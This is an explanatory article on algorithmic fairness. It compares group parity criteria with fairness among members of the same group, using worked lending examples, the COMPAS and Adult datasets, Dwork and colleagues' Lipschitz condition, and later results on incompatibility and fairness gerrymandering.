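# Fairness between groups and fairness within groups in algorithmic decisions

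## What group parity measures and what can go wrong inside a group

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science, with contributions from law, economics and philosophy, that studies whether automated decisions treat people fairly. It usually deals with selections, such as which applicants a bank gives loans to, which candidates an employer hires, or which defendants a judge releases before trial. A statistical model trained on past cases gives each person a score, which the institution uses to decide. Since about 2008, researchers have proposed dozens of tests for whether such decisions disadvantage women, Black people or members of some other group. Most of these tests compare averages by requiring a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be equal across groups. Group parity is the umbrella term for these rules.

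An institution can usually choose among many different sets of people that would make two groups' averages match, and some of those choices treat members of the same group badly relative to each other. A stronger candidate may lose to a weaker one from the same group, or all the gains may go to one part of the group. Theorems, experiments, court cases and moral arguments all bear on how often this happens and whether an institution can avoid it. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as treating people badly, as a small example shows.

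### Eight loans, twenty applicants

A bank has money for eight loans. Ten people from group A and ten from group B apply. The bank's model estimates each applicant's probability of repaying. The table lists whether each applicant would actually repay, although the bank cannot know this when it decides.

| Rank in group | A: estimate | A: would repay | B: estimate | B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
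| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.90 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | yes | 0.50 | no |
| 5 | 0.75 | yes | 0.40 | no |
| 6 | 0.70 | no | 0.30 | yes |
| 7 | 0.40 | no | 0.20 | no |
| 8 | 0.30 | yes | 0.15 | no |
| 9 | 0.20 | no | 0.10 | no |
| 10 | 0.15 | no | 0.05 | no |

An applicant is qualified if they would repay. A group's base rate is the share of the group that is qualified, which is 60% in A and 40% in B.

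A bank under no constraint lends to the eight people with the highest scores, six from A and two from B. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, which here means four loans to each group. The "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is looser. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) quotes it as requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. With eight loans, an even split is still the only one that meets the rule, because a five-three split would put the lower rate at 60% of the higher.

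In A the bank keeps its top four. It could fill the four places in B with B's top four by score, which amounts to using group-specific thresholds, a separate cut-off score for each group, here just under 0.80 for A and just under 0.50 for B. It could also hold a lottery among all ten in B, or take the bottom four, none of whom would repay. The selection rate is 40% under all three methods, so the bank passes the parity test each time.

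Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that statistical parity lets a bank accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. They added that this can happen without ill will when the bank has little data on one of the groups. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that the rule permits random, careless and malicious selection. The harm can also continue after the decision. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people hired carelessly do worse on the job, which gives their whole group a bad track record.

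### The parity criteria

Write D = 1 if the bank lends, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and G for the group. P(X | Z) is the share of people with property X among those with property Z. The criteria that recur in the literature are these:

- Statistical parity, or demographic parity, means equal selection rates: P(D=1 | G=A) = P(D=1 | G=B). The unconstrained bank has 60% against 20%.
- Equal opportunity means equal selection rates among the qualified: P(D=1 | Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 | Y=1, G=B). This rate is the true positive rate. The unconstrained bank reaches five of A's six qualified applicants and two of B's four.
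- Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and, in addition, equal false positive rates, which are the selection rates among the unqualified: P(D=1 | Y=0, G=A) = P(D=1 | Y=0, G=B). The unconstrained bank lends to one of four unqualified applicants in A and to none of six in B.
- Predictive parity means that the same share of borrowers turns out to be qualified in every group: P(Y=1 | D=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 | D=1, G=B). This share is the precision. For the unconstrained bank it is five of six in A and two of two in B.
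- Sufficiency is predictive parity plus the matching equality among the people the bank turns down: P(Y=1 | D=0, G=A) = P(Y=1 | D=0, G=B). The unconstrained bank happens to meet this extra condition, since a quarter of those it rejects in either group would have repaid, but it fails predictive parity and so fails sufficiency.

Equal opportunity and predictive parity are easy to confuse. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, distinguish them by the denominator of the rate each one compares. In lending, equal opportunity compares true positive rates, the share who get a loan among people who would repay, while predictive parity compares precision, the share who repay among people who get a loan.

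The next table gives all the figures. Those for the lottery are averages over many draws.

| | A: six chosen | B: two chosen | A: top four | B: top four | B: lottery | B: bottom four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| Precision | 83% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
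| Qualified among the rejected | 25% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 40% | 67% |

So the criteria that use repayment detect the lottery and the choice of the bottom four, but only because the bank chose well in A. If the bank draws lots among all twenty applicants, each has a 40% chance, and statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all hold on average. Hardt and colleagues note that a rule that ignores every fact about the applicants always satisfies equalized odds.

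The criteria can also miss a strange choice in one group even when the bank selects carefully in the other. Suppose the bank makes only five loans, to A's top three applicants and B's top two. It reaches half of the qualified people in each group and lends to nobody unqualified, so equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold. If B's two loans went instead to the applicants ranked third and sixth, who would also repay, every rate would stay the same, but applicants with estimates of 0.90 and 0.80 would have lost to applicants with 0.60 and 0.30. A bank that follows its scores would not do this on purpose, but it would violate no group criterion if it did. Each criterion depends only on how many qualified and unqualified applicants are selected and rejected in each group, not on how the applicants are ranked.

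*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) shows the same thing in a hiring example. Sixteen of twenty men and two of twenty women are qualified, and the employer has nine places. To satisfy equalized odds, the employer hires eight qualified men and one qualified woman, half of the qualified applicants in each group. The employer can choose any eight of the sixteen qualified men.

Two well-known results from 2016 show that criteria for fairness between groups can conflict with each other. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that a given score means the same probability in every group, that the average score among positives is the same in every group, and that the average score among negatives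 is too. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that when base rates differ and precision is equal but imperfect, the groups' false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal, because false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate, where p is a group's base rate. Neither result addresses how members of the same group fare relative to each other.

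### Five meanings of "worse within a group"

Papers that report harm inside a group have at least five different things in mind.

One problem that can arise within a group is that benefits become more unequal. Suppose a bank has $40,000 to lend to group B. It can make four loans of $10,000, or one of $37,000 and three of $1,000. The selection rate and the group's total are the same either way, but the second option divides the money less equally. Researchers call this spread within-group inequality and measure it with an inequality index, a formula that turns a distribution into a single number.

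Others mean that a decision breaks the within-group order, the ranking of one group's members by estimated qualification. Baumann and colleagues consider this order intact only if everyone the bank selects in a group has a higher estimated probability than everyone it rejects in that group, so one inverted pair violates the condition. They reserve "extreme form" for the reverse ranking, where everyone selected ranks below everyone rejected. The bank produces this reverse ranking when it lends to B's bottom four.

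A third complaint is that a subgroup gets nothing. Suppose five of B's applicants are men and five are women, and the top four are all men. If the bank lends to the top four, it keeps parity between A and B and follows the ranking inside B, but no woman in B gets a loan. If it lends instead to the men ranked first and second and the women ranked fifth and sixth, women are no longer excluded, but the men ranked third and fourth lose out to people ranked below them. Addressing the complaint about exclusion can therefore create a complaint about ranking, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

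Before the lottery, all ten members of B have the same chance, and in that sense none has a grievance against another. The draw almost always creates one, because only one of the 210 equally likely sets of four is the top four, and any other set passes over a stronger candidate for a weaker one. Equalized odds can require lotteries in practice. Suppose the bank predicts repayment well in A and poorly in B. At a false positive rate of 10%, it might find 80% of the qualified applicants in A and only 50% in B. It cannot raise B's figure without better data, so it has to lower A's. The standard method, which Barocas and colleagues explain, is to mix rules at random, for instance by deciding some of A's applications by score and the others by a weighted coin. Equal opportunity does not need this, according to Hardt and colleagues, because different cut-offs for the two groups are enough.

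Finally, a whole group can end up worse off, meaning that some members lose and none gain. The bank can reach statistical parity by cutting A's loans from six to two. Both groups then have a selection rate of 20%, but B has gained nothing. Reaching parity by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. Even a bank that lends to nobody satisfies statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

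These problems differ from the complaint that similar people in *different* groups get different treatment. When the bank takes the top four from each group, A's fifth applicant, at 0.75, is refused a loan and B's fourth, at 0.50, gets one. A's fifth applicant may well object, but nobody in either group has lost to a weaker member of their own group.

The literature often conflates the two complaints, partly because the term "individual fairness" covers both pairs within a group and pairs across groups. It requires that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly, whatever their group. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict with group-specific thresholds, which separate close neighbours who belong to different groups. This is a real drawback of parity, but it arises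 between groups. The order within a group can break even when similar members are treated similarly. The lottery in B gives all ten members the same chance, and it will still almost certainly break the order among them.

### Two datasets: COMPAS and Adult

Much of the experimental evidence comes from two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) surveys 558 articles published between 2014 and June 2021 and finds that 118 use Adult and 81 use COMPAS, while the next most popular dataset appears in 35. Researchers still test methods on both, as in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025).

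COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's reporters built the dataset of the same name for *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. The dataset includes age, sex, race, prior offences and whether the police arrested the person again within two years. Researchers commonly use a cleaned set of 6,172 defendants, or the 5,278 of them who are Black or white.

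ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had such a score. Northpointe answered that its tool satisfied predictive parity, and ProPublica's own tables largely support this. Among defendants scored as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova pointed out that predictive parity made some gap in error rates unavoidable, because the base rates of reoffending differed (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants). The dispute was about comparisons between races and did not address whether the tool ranked Black defendants correctly against other Black defendants.

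Two features of COMPAS matter for interpreting later experiments. First, a "positive" prediction brings a penalty rather than a benefit such as a loan, so a judge violates the within-group order by detaining a lower-risk defendant and freeing a higher-risk one of the same race. Second, the outcome is a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* warns that if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, a model with equal true positive rates on these data may have unequal rates when measured against actual crimes. The data also contain a processing error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year files kept too many of the people who reoffended, which makes recidivism look more common than it was.

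The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) has records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, with 14 attributes such as age, education, occupation, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24% do, according to *Reranking individuals* (2024). Nobody receives anything based on the prediction, so any talk of benefits is an analogy. When a paper reports that a method "selects" more women in Adult, it means that the model labels more women as high earners.

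The $50,000 line also distorts results. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Retiring Adult* that in 1994 it was at the 76th percentile of US incomes, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Because only about 11% of women were above the line, a method that labels 24% of women as high earners must be wrong about more than half of the women it picks, even if it ranks them perfectly. Ding, Hardt and colleagues rebuilt the data with exact incomes and moved the line between $6,000 and $70,000. Reaching statistical parity reduced a model's accuracy much more when the line was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. They also published replacement datasets from more recent census surveys.

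## The 2012 argument for treating similar people similarly

The formal idea of individual fairness comes largely from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which turned the principle that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly into a mathematical condition. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel presented the paper at a theory conference in 2012. Later papers cite it both for the claim that parity conflicts with individual fairness and for a method of achieving the two together. The conflict it describes is mostly between people in different groups, though, and the method comes with a guarantee for people in the same group.

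"Fairness Through Awareness" was written with online advertising in mind. A 2010 Wall Street Journal article had described an ad network that used browsing and shopping data to sort website visitors into 66 categories. Capital One used a visitor's category to decide which credit card to offer. A system like this could steer members of a minority towards worse cards. The paper looks for a rule that would protect people whatever the company's intentions, and it uses three examples to argue that statistical parity is not such a rule.

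### Three cases where parity does not protect individuals

"Fairness Through Awareness" describes a case it calls "reduced utility". Suppose that in group S the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. A company that wants talent but does not know this recruits people with a background in economics. It can hire from both groups at the same rate and still choose less talented members of S over more talented ones, which breaks the within-group order if talent is the measure of qualification. The error comes from ignoring group membership, so hiding the group label from the company would not help.

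In a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a company deliberately picks unqualified members of S so that it can later point to their bad record. Random selection, as by the firm in Barocas and colleagues' example that hires carelessly from one group, has the same effect without the malice. It also ignores which members of S are better qualified. Dwork and colleagues add a variant that apparently happens in practice. Auditors check whether certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms invite enough of them but take less care to invite the best. Their source is a private communication, the only evidence in the three cases that is not hypothetical.

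The remaining case, "subset targeting", arises because parity for S does not imply parity for subgroups of S. An advertiser can show an ad equally often to S and to everyone else, but choose members of S who are likely to want the product and non-members who are unlikely to want it. Nearly all the clicks then come from S.

A medical example later in the paper is more troubling. With round numbers, suppose that 100 people are HIV-positive, that 10 of them have AIDS, and that 10,000 people are HIV-negative. An advertiser puts the 10 people with AIDS into one category together with 1,000 HIV-negative people. The category contains 10% of each group, so statistical parity holds between HIV-positive and HIV-negative people. The advertiser then refuses to do business with anyone in the category. Everyone with AIDS loses access, at the price of a tenth of the HIV-negative customers. (Researchers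 later responded by requiring parity for many overlapping subgroups at once.)

The three cases show that parity is not sufficient for fair treatment, but they don't show that parity causes the unfair treatment, because a company under no parity rule could make the same choices. The interview example comes closest to showing a harm caused by parity, since a company that must fill an interview quota and does not care how has a reason to fill it carelessly. Even then, the company could meet the quota by inviting the best candidates.

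### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues start from a similarity metric, a number d(x, y) for each pair of people that says how different they are for the task at hand. A distance of 0 means that the two are alike in every way that matters. The algorithm, M, gives each person a probability of each outcome, so it may involve chance. The fairness condition is

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

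Here Mx is the set of probabilities that person x faces, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. (In the earlier formulas, D stood for the bank's decision.) The formula means that the treatment of two people must not differ by more than the people themselves do. This is a Lipschitz condition, the general mathematical term for a cap on how fast an output can change as the input changes.

The simplest choice for D is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, where P and Q are the two people's probabilities and the sum runs over the outcomes a. When the only outcomes are "loan" and "no loan", this is the difference between their chances of a loan. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. "Fairness Through Awareness" also considers a version of D that uses ratios. Chances of 1% and 5% are only four percentage points apart, but one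 is five times the other, so the difference is large under the ratio version.

A bank can always satisfy the condition by giving everybody the same chance, but that rule is useless. In the 2012 paper, the bank therefore also states how much it loses from each outcome for each person. The method then picks the rule with the lowest expected loss among all those that satisfy the condition. Finding that rule means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

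*Fairness Through Awareness* acknowledges that the similarity metric is the difficult part. It calls for a metric that is public and open to revision, and assumes that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would supply it. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in a set of Harvard lecture notes called *Fairness in Machine Learning*, still describe the choice of metric as unclear, both because law and ethics restrict which features may count and because closeness on some features has no obvious meaning. They mention asking randomly chosen people how similar two individuals seem and learning a metric from the answers. Who should have the final say is also a moral dispute. They also give a definition that needs no metric, under which nobody should prefer another person's outcome probabilities to their own. This definition is of little use for loans, because every applicant wants one and so all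 applicants would have to get the same chance.

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a bank can treat two similar applicants, even when one is stronger, so it is not a rule that protects stronger candidates from weaker ones. Take the bank with eight loans and twenty applicants, and let the distance between two applicants be the difference between their estimated probabilities of repaying. With no constraint, the bank lends to everyone with an estimate of 0.70 or more. Group B's second applicant, at 0.80, is certain to get a loan, and B's third, at 0.60, has no chance. Their estimates differ by 0.20 but their chances of a loan differ by 1, so the bank violates the condition inside group B before it has adopted any parity rule. Any sharp cut-off has this problem if there are people close to it on both sides.

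To satisfy the condition, the bank has to use chance. For example, it could give each applicant a probability of a loan equal to their estimate. But then, as with the lottery in B, loans will sometimes not follow the ranking within a group, because B's third applicant may get a loan when B's second does not.

The condition also limits how much two applicants' chances can differ, but not which applicant gets the higher chance. Suppose the bank gave each applicant a chance equal to one minus their estimate. The differences between applicants would be as large as before, so the condition would still hold, but the applicants with the lowest estimates would have the highest chances. Dwork and colleagues intend this flexibility. They point out that one advertiser may want customers with good credit while another wants customers with low credit, and both can use the same metric.

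Treating similar people similarly protects against a self-fulfilling prophecy because the rule applies to pairs of people in different groups. A bank that wanted to lend to the worst applicants in B would have to give equally bad applicants in A similar chances of a loan, which would make the plan expensive and defeat its purpose.

Comparing people within the same group guards against a different abuse, which "Fairness Through Awareness" calls "reverse tokenism". A bank accused of discrimination for rejecting someone from S can point to a clearly better applicant from outside S whom it also rejected. It may have rejected that applicant just to have this defense. The Lipschitz condition prevents the bank from singling out one good applicant in this way, because it would have to treat very similar applicants from outside S about as badly.

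### How large a gap can remain between groups

If a bank treats similar people similarly, its selection rates may still differ between groups. Dwork and colleagues worked out by how much. Their main illustration, scaled to 1,000 people, looks like this:

| | Low credit | High credit | Share with low credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group S (100 people) | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Group T (900 people) | 90 | 810 | 10% |

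Suppose people with the same credit are at distance 0, whichever group they belong to, and people with low and high credit are 0.5 apart. The bank may then give people with high credit a chance of a loan that is at most 50 percentage points higher. Suppose it uses the full 50 points, giving everyone with low credit a 25% chance and everyone with high credit a 75% chance. In S, where 90% of people have low credit, the selection rate is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30%. In T, where 10% have low credit, it is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 75% = 70%, which leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups.

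The earthmover distance gives the same number directly. It is the smallest average distance the members of S must move for S to have the same distribution as T. Here 80% of S has to move from low credit to high credit, a distance of 0.5, so the earthmover distance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. By Theorem 3.3 of the paper, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in selection rates that any Lipschitz rule can leave between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them.

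The gap cannot be larger because the Lipschitz condition limits the difference between any two people. The earthmover distance is the average distance between matched people when the members of S are matched with members of T to make that average as small as possible. Under the Lipschitz condition, the chances of selection in each matched pair differ by at most the distance between the two people. Averaged over all the pairs, the two groups' selection rates therefore differ by at most the earthmover distance.

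Proving that some rule reaches this limit is harder and uses linear programming duality. Here, duality means that finding the largest possible gap and finding the way to move the people that covers the least total distance are the same problem in two forms. This half of the theorem needs distances of at most 1, since chances cannot differ by more than 1. If low and high credit were 3 apart, the earthmover distance would be 2.4, but the gap could not exceed 0.8. For the version of D that uses ratios, the paper proves only that the gap cannot be larger than the earthmover distance, and leaves the exact value as an open question.

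The theorem also applies to the twenty loan applicants. Because each person has a single score, pairing the top applicant in A with the top applicant in B, the second with the second, and so on gives the smallest average difference in estimates, which is 0.20. So a bank that treats similar applicants similarly can leave a gap of at most 20 points between A and B. The unconstrained bank has a gap of 40 points (60% against 20%), twice the limit under this metric.

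The theorem concerns the worst case, though readers sometimes think it shows more. Every Lipschitz rule comes close to parity when the earthmover distance is small, but only some are far from parity when it is large. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) write in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that the two kinds of fairness cannot hold at once if the groups have very different distributions. That is too strong, because a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies both, however different the groups are.

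Some experimental evidence supports the weaker claim that the conflict tends to grow as the groups move apart. Wu and colleagues describe a test, from Wanying Zhou's doctoral work, of a method that edits the input data to bring a model closer to statistical parity. On the Adult income data, individual fairness fell more when the groups were further apart, especially when the distance came from a difference in averages. They do not report pairs within a group separately from pairs across groups, so the result provides little evidence about harm within a group.

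### "Fair affirmative action"

The example with 1,000 people raises the question of whether the bank should also impose parity. Dwork and colleagues warn that individual fairness alone can allow serious harm to a group. Suppose a lender shows one ad to people with high credit and another, with worse terms, to people with low credit. A lender that dislikes S can replace the second ad with an openly hostile message. The message drives away 90% of S and only 10% of T, yet the lender still treats people with the same credit identically.

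Imposing both conditions in full has a different problem. Let a be the chance of a loan for anyone with low credit and b the chance for anyone with high credit. Group membership cannot matter, because people with the same credit are at distance 0. Parity then requires

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b,

which is true only if a = b. The bank has to give everyone the same chance and can make no use of credit at all. Allowing small differences hardly helps. If people with the same credit in different groups could differ by 2 percentage points, people with high credit could still be at most 2.5 points ahead of people with low credit in their own group. This is the collapse that the authors describe. It is a cost to everyone with high credit, in both groups, and it comes from insisting on parity and on equal treatment across groups at the same time.

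The authors' solution is to keep parity, keep the Lipschitz condition for pairs inside S and for pairs inside T, and relax it for pairs with one member in each group. They think this fits the idea of preferential treatment, which by its nature treats members of S differently from members of T. It also makes sense if the distances between groups are less reliable than the distances within them. The procedure has two steps:

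1. Match each member of S to members of T, with weights that say how much each match counts. Taken together the matches must cover T evenly, members of S who are similar must have similar matches, and the total distance must be as small as possible.
2. Find the best Lipschitz rule for T alone. Each member of S then gets the weighted average of the chances of their matches in T. (The company's losses on members of S enter this step through their matches, unless there is a reason to leave them out.)

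In the example, the matching with the smallest total distance assigns S's high-credit members to T's high-credit members. It assigns S's low-credit members to T's high-credit members with weight 8/9 and to T's low-credit members with weight 1/9. Suppose the second step gives T's low-credit members a 30% chance of a loan and its high-credit members a 75% chance. Then S's high-credit members have a 75% chance, and its low-credit members have a chance of 8/9 × 75% + 1/9 × 30% = 70%. The second row of the table shows this result, and other rows show some alternatives.

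| Chance of a loan | S, low credit | S, high credit | T, low credit | T, high credit | Rate in S | Rate in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for both groups, no parity | 30% | 75% | 30% | 75% | 34.5% | 70.5% |
| Fair affirmative action | 70% | 75% | 30% | 75% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Same chance for everyone | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Reversed order in S | 75% | 30% | 30% | 75% | 70.5% | 70.5% |

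Compared with the first row, fair affirmative action makes nobody in S worse off, and S's stronger members are still ahead of its weaker ones. The people with a complaint are the 90 low-credit members of T, who have a 30% chance, while people in S with the same credit have a 70% chance. Each member of S has a largest violation, which is the most by which the difference between their treatment and that of anyone in T exceeds the allowed difference. "Fairness Through Awareness" proves that the average of these violations is at most the total distance from the first step, here 0.4. In the example the average is 0.36, because 90% of S is 40 percentage points ahead of T's low-credit members and the other 10% are within the limit.

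The paper proves that a company can always achieve statistical parity while meeting the Lipschitz condition within each group, however different the groups are. Any violations of the condition are between people in different groups. Parity therefore does not have to harm people relative to members of their own group. Wu and colleagues read this part of the paper the same way.

The guarantee's value to members of S is less clear, because the Lipschitz condition only limits how much treatment can differ. In the last row of the table, S's low-credit members have a 75% chance and its high-credit members 30%. This rule also satisfies parity and the Lipschitz condition within both groups, but it reverses the order in S. The 2012 procedure avoids this reversal because matching S's strongest members to T's weakest would increase the total distance. "Fairness Through Awareness" notes more generally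 that this method guards against the self-fulfilling prophecy better than simply dropping the condition between groups. The protection of stronger members of S therefore depends on the matching step, and a company that skips that step can lose this protection while still meeting the guarantee.

Even the proper procedure narrows the differences within S. High credit raised an S member's chance of a loan by 45 percentage points before, and raises it by only 5 afterwards. Whether that is a harm depends on what fairness within a group means. Chances within S are more equal, so a measure of inequality in those chances would improve. But the bank now chooses by a lottery in which members of S have nearly the same chances, so weaker members will more often get a loan when stronger ones do not.

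The 2012 argument was made with advertisements in mind, and showing a good offer to one person does not take it away from another. Lending to one person from a fixed budget leaves less for others. The first row of the table gives an average of 669 loans and the second gives 705. If the bank could afford only 669 and reduced every chance in proportion, the chance for S's high-credit members would fall from 75% to about 71%. Others in S would then gain partly because these members' chances fell.

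"Fairness Through Awareness" also suggests changing the metric. One argument for affirmative action is that existing measures miss potential that people had no chance to develop. On this view, one of the strongest people in S resembles one of the strongest people in T, even if their scores differ. A company could adjust the distances between members of different groups until the earthmover distance between the groups is small, and leave the distances within each group unchanged. The Lipschitz condition would then produce parity by itself. Some colleges did something similar when they added points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants.

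### When the most accurate form of parity conflicts with individual fairness

A lottery satisfies both parity and individual fairness, but few institutions would want one. Shizhou Xu and Thomas Strohmer therefore asked a narrower question in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. They start with a model's prediction for each person and adjust the predictions until every group has the same distribution. This is stricter than equal selection rates, which only require the same share of each group to be above a cut-off. Among the adjustments that equalize the distributions, they study the one with the smallest average squared change in the predictions.

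When a prediction is a single number, the best adjustment matches people from each group by percentile. For example, suppose a college predicts the grades of equal numbers of men and women. It pairs the man and woman at the same percentile of their own sex and gives both the average of their two predictions. If the predictions for women are 0.2 grade points higher than those for men at every percentile, each man's prediction rises by 0.1 and each woman's falls by 0.1.

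If a man and a woman both start at 3.4, the adjustment moves him to 3.5 and her to 3.3. Xu and Strohmer use a Lipschitz condition that lets the final difference be up to K times the original difference, where K can be any constant. The original difference here is 0, so the final difference would also have to be 0, and the adjustment violates the condition for every K. This argument is the core of the proof of their main theorem, which covers any case where the original predictions did not already satisfy parity. Partial adjustments also violate the condition, because even a tiny shift separates the pair. The theorem assumes that the adjustment covers every possible prediction in every group, so that a pair like this is possible, but the pair need not occur in the data.

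Two men who started at 3.4 and 3.3 end up at 3.5 and 3.4, in the same order and exactly as far apart as before. The adjustment fails the Lipschitz condition for every K, yet it doesn't change the order or the gaps among the men or among the women. The theorem is correct, but it concerns pairs in different groups, so in this example it is not evidence of harm within groups.

In other cases, the adjustment can also stretch or compress the differences within a group. Suppose both sets of predictions are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for men and 0.6 for women. The common distribution has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the adjustment doubles every difference between two men and reduces every difference between two women by a third. A Lipschitz condition with K = 1 would forbid the doubling, even though everyone keeps the same rank within their group. In the paper's terms, optimal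 parity preserves "relative similarity", a person's position within their own group, while individual fairness requires "absolute similarity", their position among everybody.

Adding randomness resolves the conflict only if it also removes most of the information. If the college adds random noise that averages out to zero, the man and the woman who both started at 3.4 still have different predictions on average. If it adds the same kind of noise to both, their noisy predictions are centred on different values. Xu and Strohmer prove both points and set aside lotteries and constant predictions as fair in name only.

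Their positive results use a looser standard, which requires that people whose predictions start less than ε apart end less than δ apart. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, this lets two people with identical predictions end up slightly apart. Optimal parity meets the standard if no prediction moves by more than (δ − ε)/2, because two people who start less than ε apart can each move by that amount and still end less than δ apart. In the grades example every prediction moves by 0.1, so parity is compatible with a rule that people who start within 0.1 of each other must end within 0.3. If they had to end within 0.2 instead, the college could safely make half of the adjustment, which would halve the gap between men and women.

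The researchers also applied their formula to real data, predicting the grades of 20,454 law students and the crime rates of 1,994 US communities. With one model, they estimated that a law student's prediction could move by up to 0.959. When they set the standard to allow 30%, 60% or 90% of the movement needed for full parity, they could guarantee 30%, 60% or 90% of the adjustment. These shares follow from the formula itself, so the experiment illustrates the formula but hardly tests it. The estimate of the largest movement is also an upper bound, so the true conflict may be milder.

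Xu and Strohmer also argue that maximising accuracy partly answers two of the three objections from 2011, reduced utility and the self-fulfilling prophecy, because an institution that wants accurate predictions will choose carefully in every group. This addresses carelessness, but it is a weak answer to malice, since a company that wants to discredit a group is not trying to be accurate. By reduced utility, Xu and Strohmer mean the accuracy lost under any parity rule, whereas Dwork and colleagues described a company that misjudges talent because it does not understand one of the groups. Such a company could carefully maximise the wrong thing. Xu and Strohmer acknowledge that they do not answer the third objection, subset targeting.

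### What the short incompatibility argument assumes

Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a shorter version of the same argument in their 2026 review and conclude that parity and individual fairness are incompatible except in trivial cases. If predictions do not satisfy parity, any adjustment that fixes this must depend on group membership, so it must change some prediction differently for two groups. Two people with that prediction, one from each group, were at distance 0 but now get different results, which violates the Lipschitz condition for any constant.

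The argument depends on how it measures similarity. The review defines similarity using only non-sensitive features, which exclude group membership. A man and a woman who share those features are therefore at distance 0, and any rule that treats them differently is unfair by definition. The key step also measures the distance between two predictions instead of between two people. The review describes the pair as having identical features as well as identical predictions, but people often get the same prediction for different reasons. One applicant may have a high income and a short credit history, and another a low income and a long credit history. If the metric counts these as differences, the two applicants are not at distance 0, and the Lipschitz condition allows some difference in treatment.

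Dwork and colleagues did not restrict the metric in this way. In their example of the company that recruits people with a background in economics, a good metric has to take group membership into account, because the same background indicates high talent in one group and low talent in the other. Two people with identical records can then be far apart, and treating them identically would be a mistake. The short argument does not apply there. It applies when the features indicate the same thing in both groups and the metric rightly ignores membership. The conflict is then real, but it is between members of different groups.

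In their review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite dissenting work on "accurate fairness", which ties each person's treatment to their true outcome. They take this work to suggest that some of the apparent trade-offs come from biased data rather than from the mathematics.

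## Parity for many overlapping subgroups

A bank can lend to equal shares of Black and white applicants, and to equal shares of women and men, while refusing every Black woman. In an example from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, and the bank lends to every Black man, every white woman and nobody else.

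| Selection rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. The harm is the exclusion of a subgroup, as in Dwork and colleagues' subset targeting, and checking race and gender separately will not reveal it. Equalized odds may not reveal it either, because if half the people in each combination would repay, the bank reaches half of the qualified and half of the unqualified people of each race and each gender.

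Parity for every combination of race and gender guarantees parity for race and for gender, because the rate for a race is an average of the rates for its men and women. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes this point, and adds that hiding race from a model does not remove the risk of discrimination, since a home address can act as a proxy for race.

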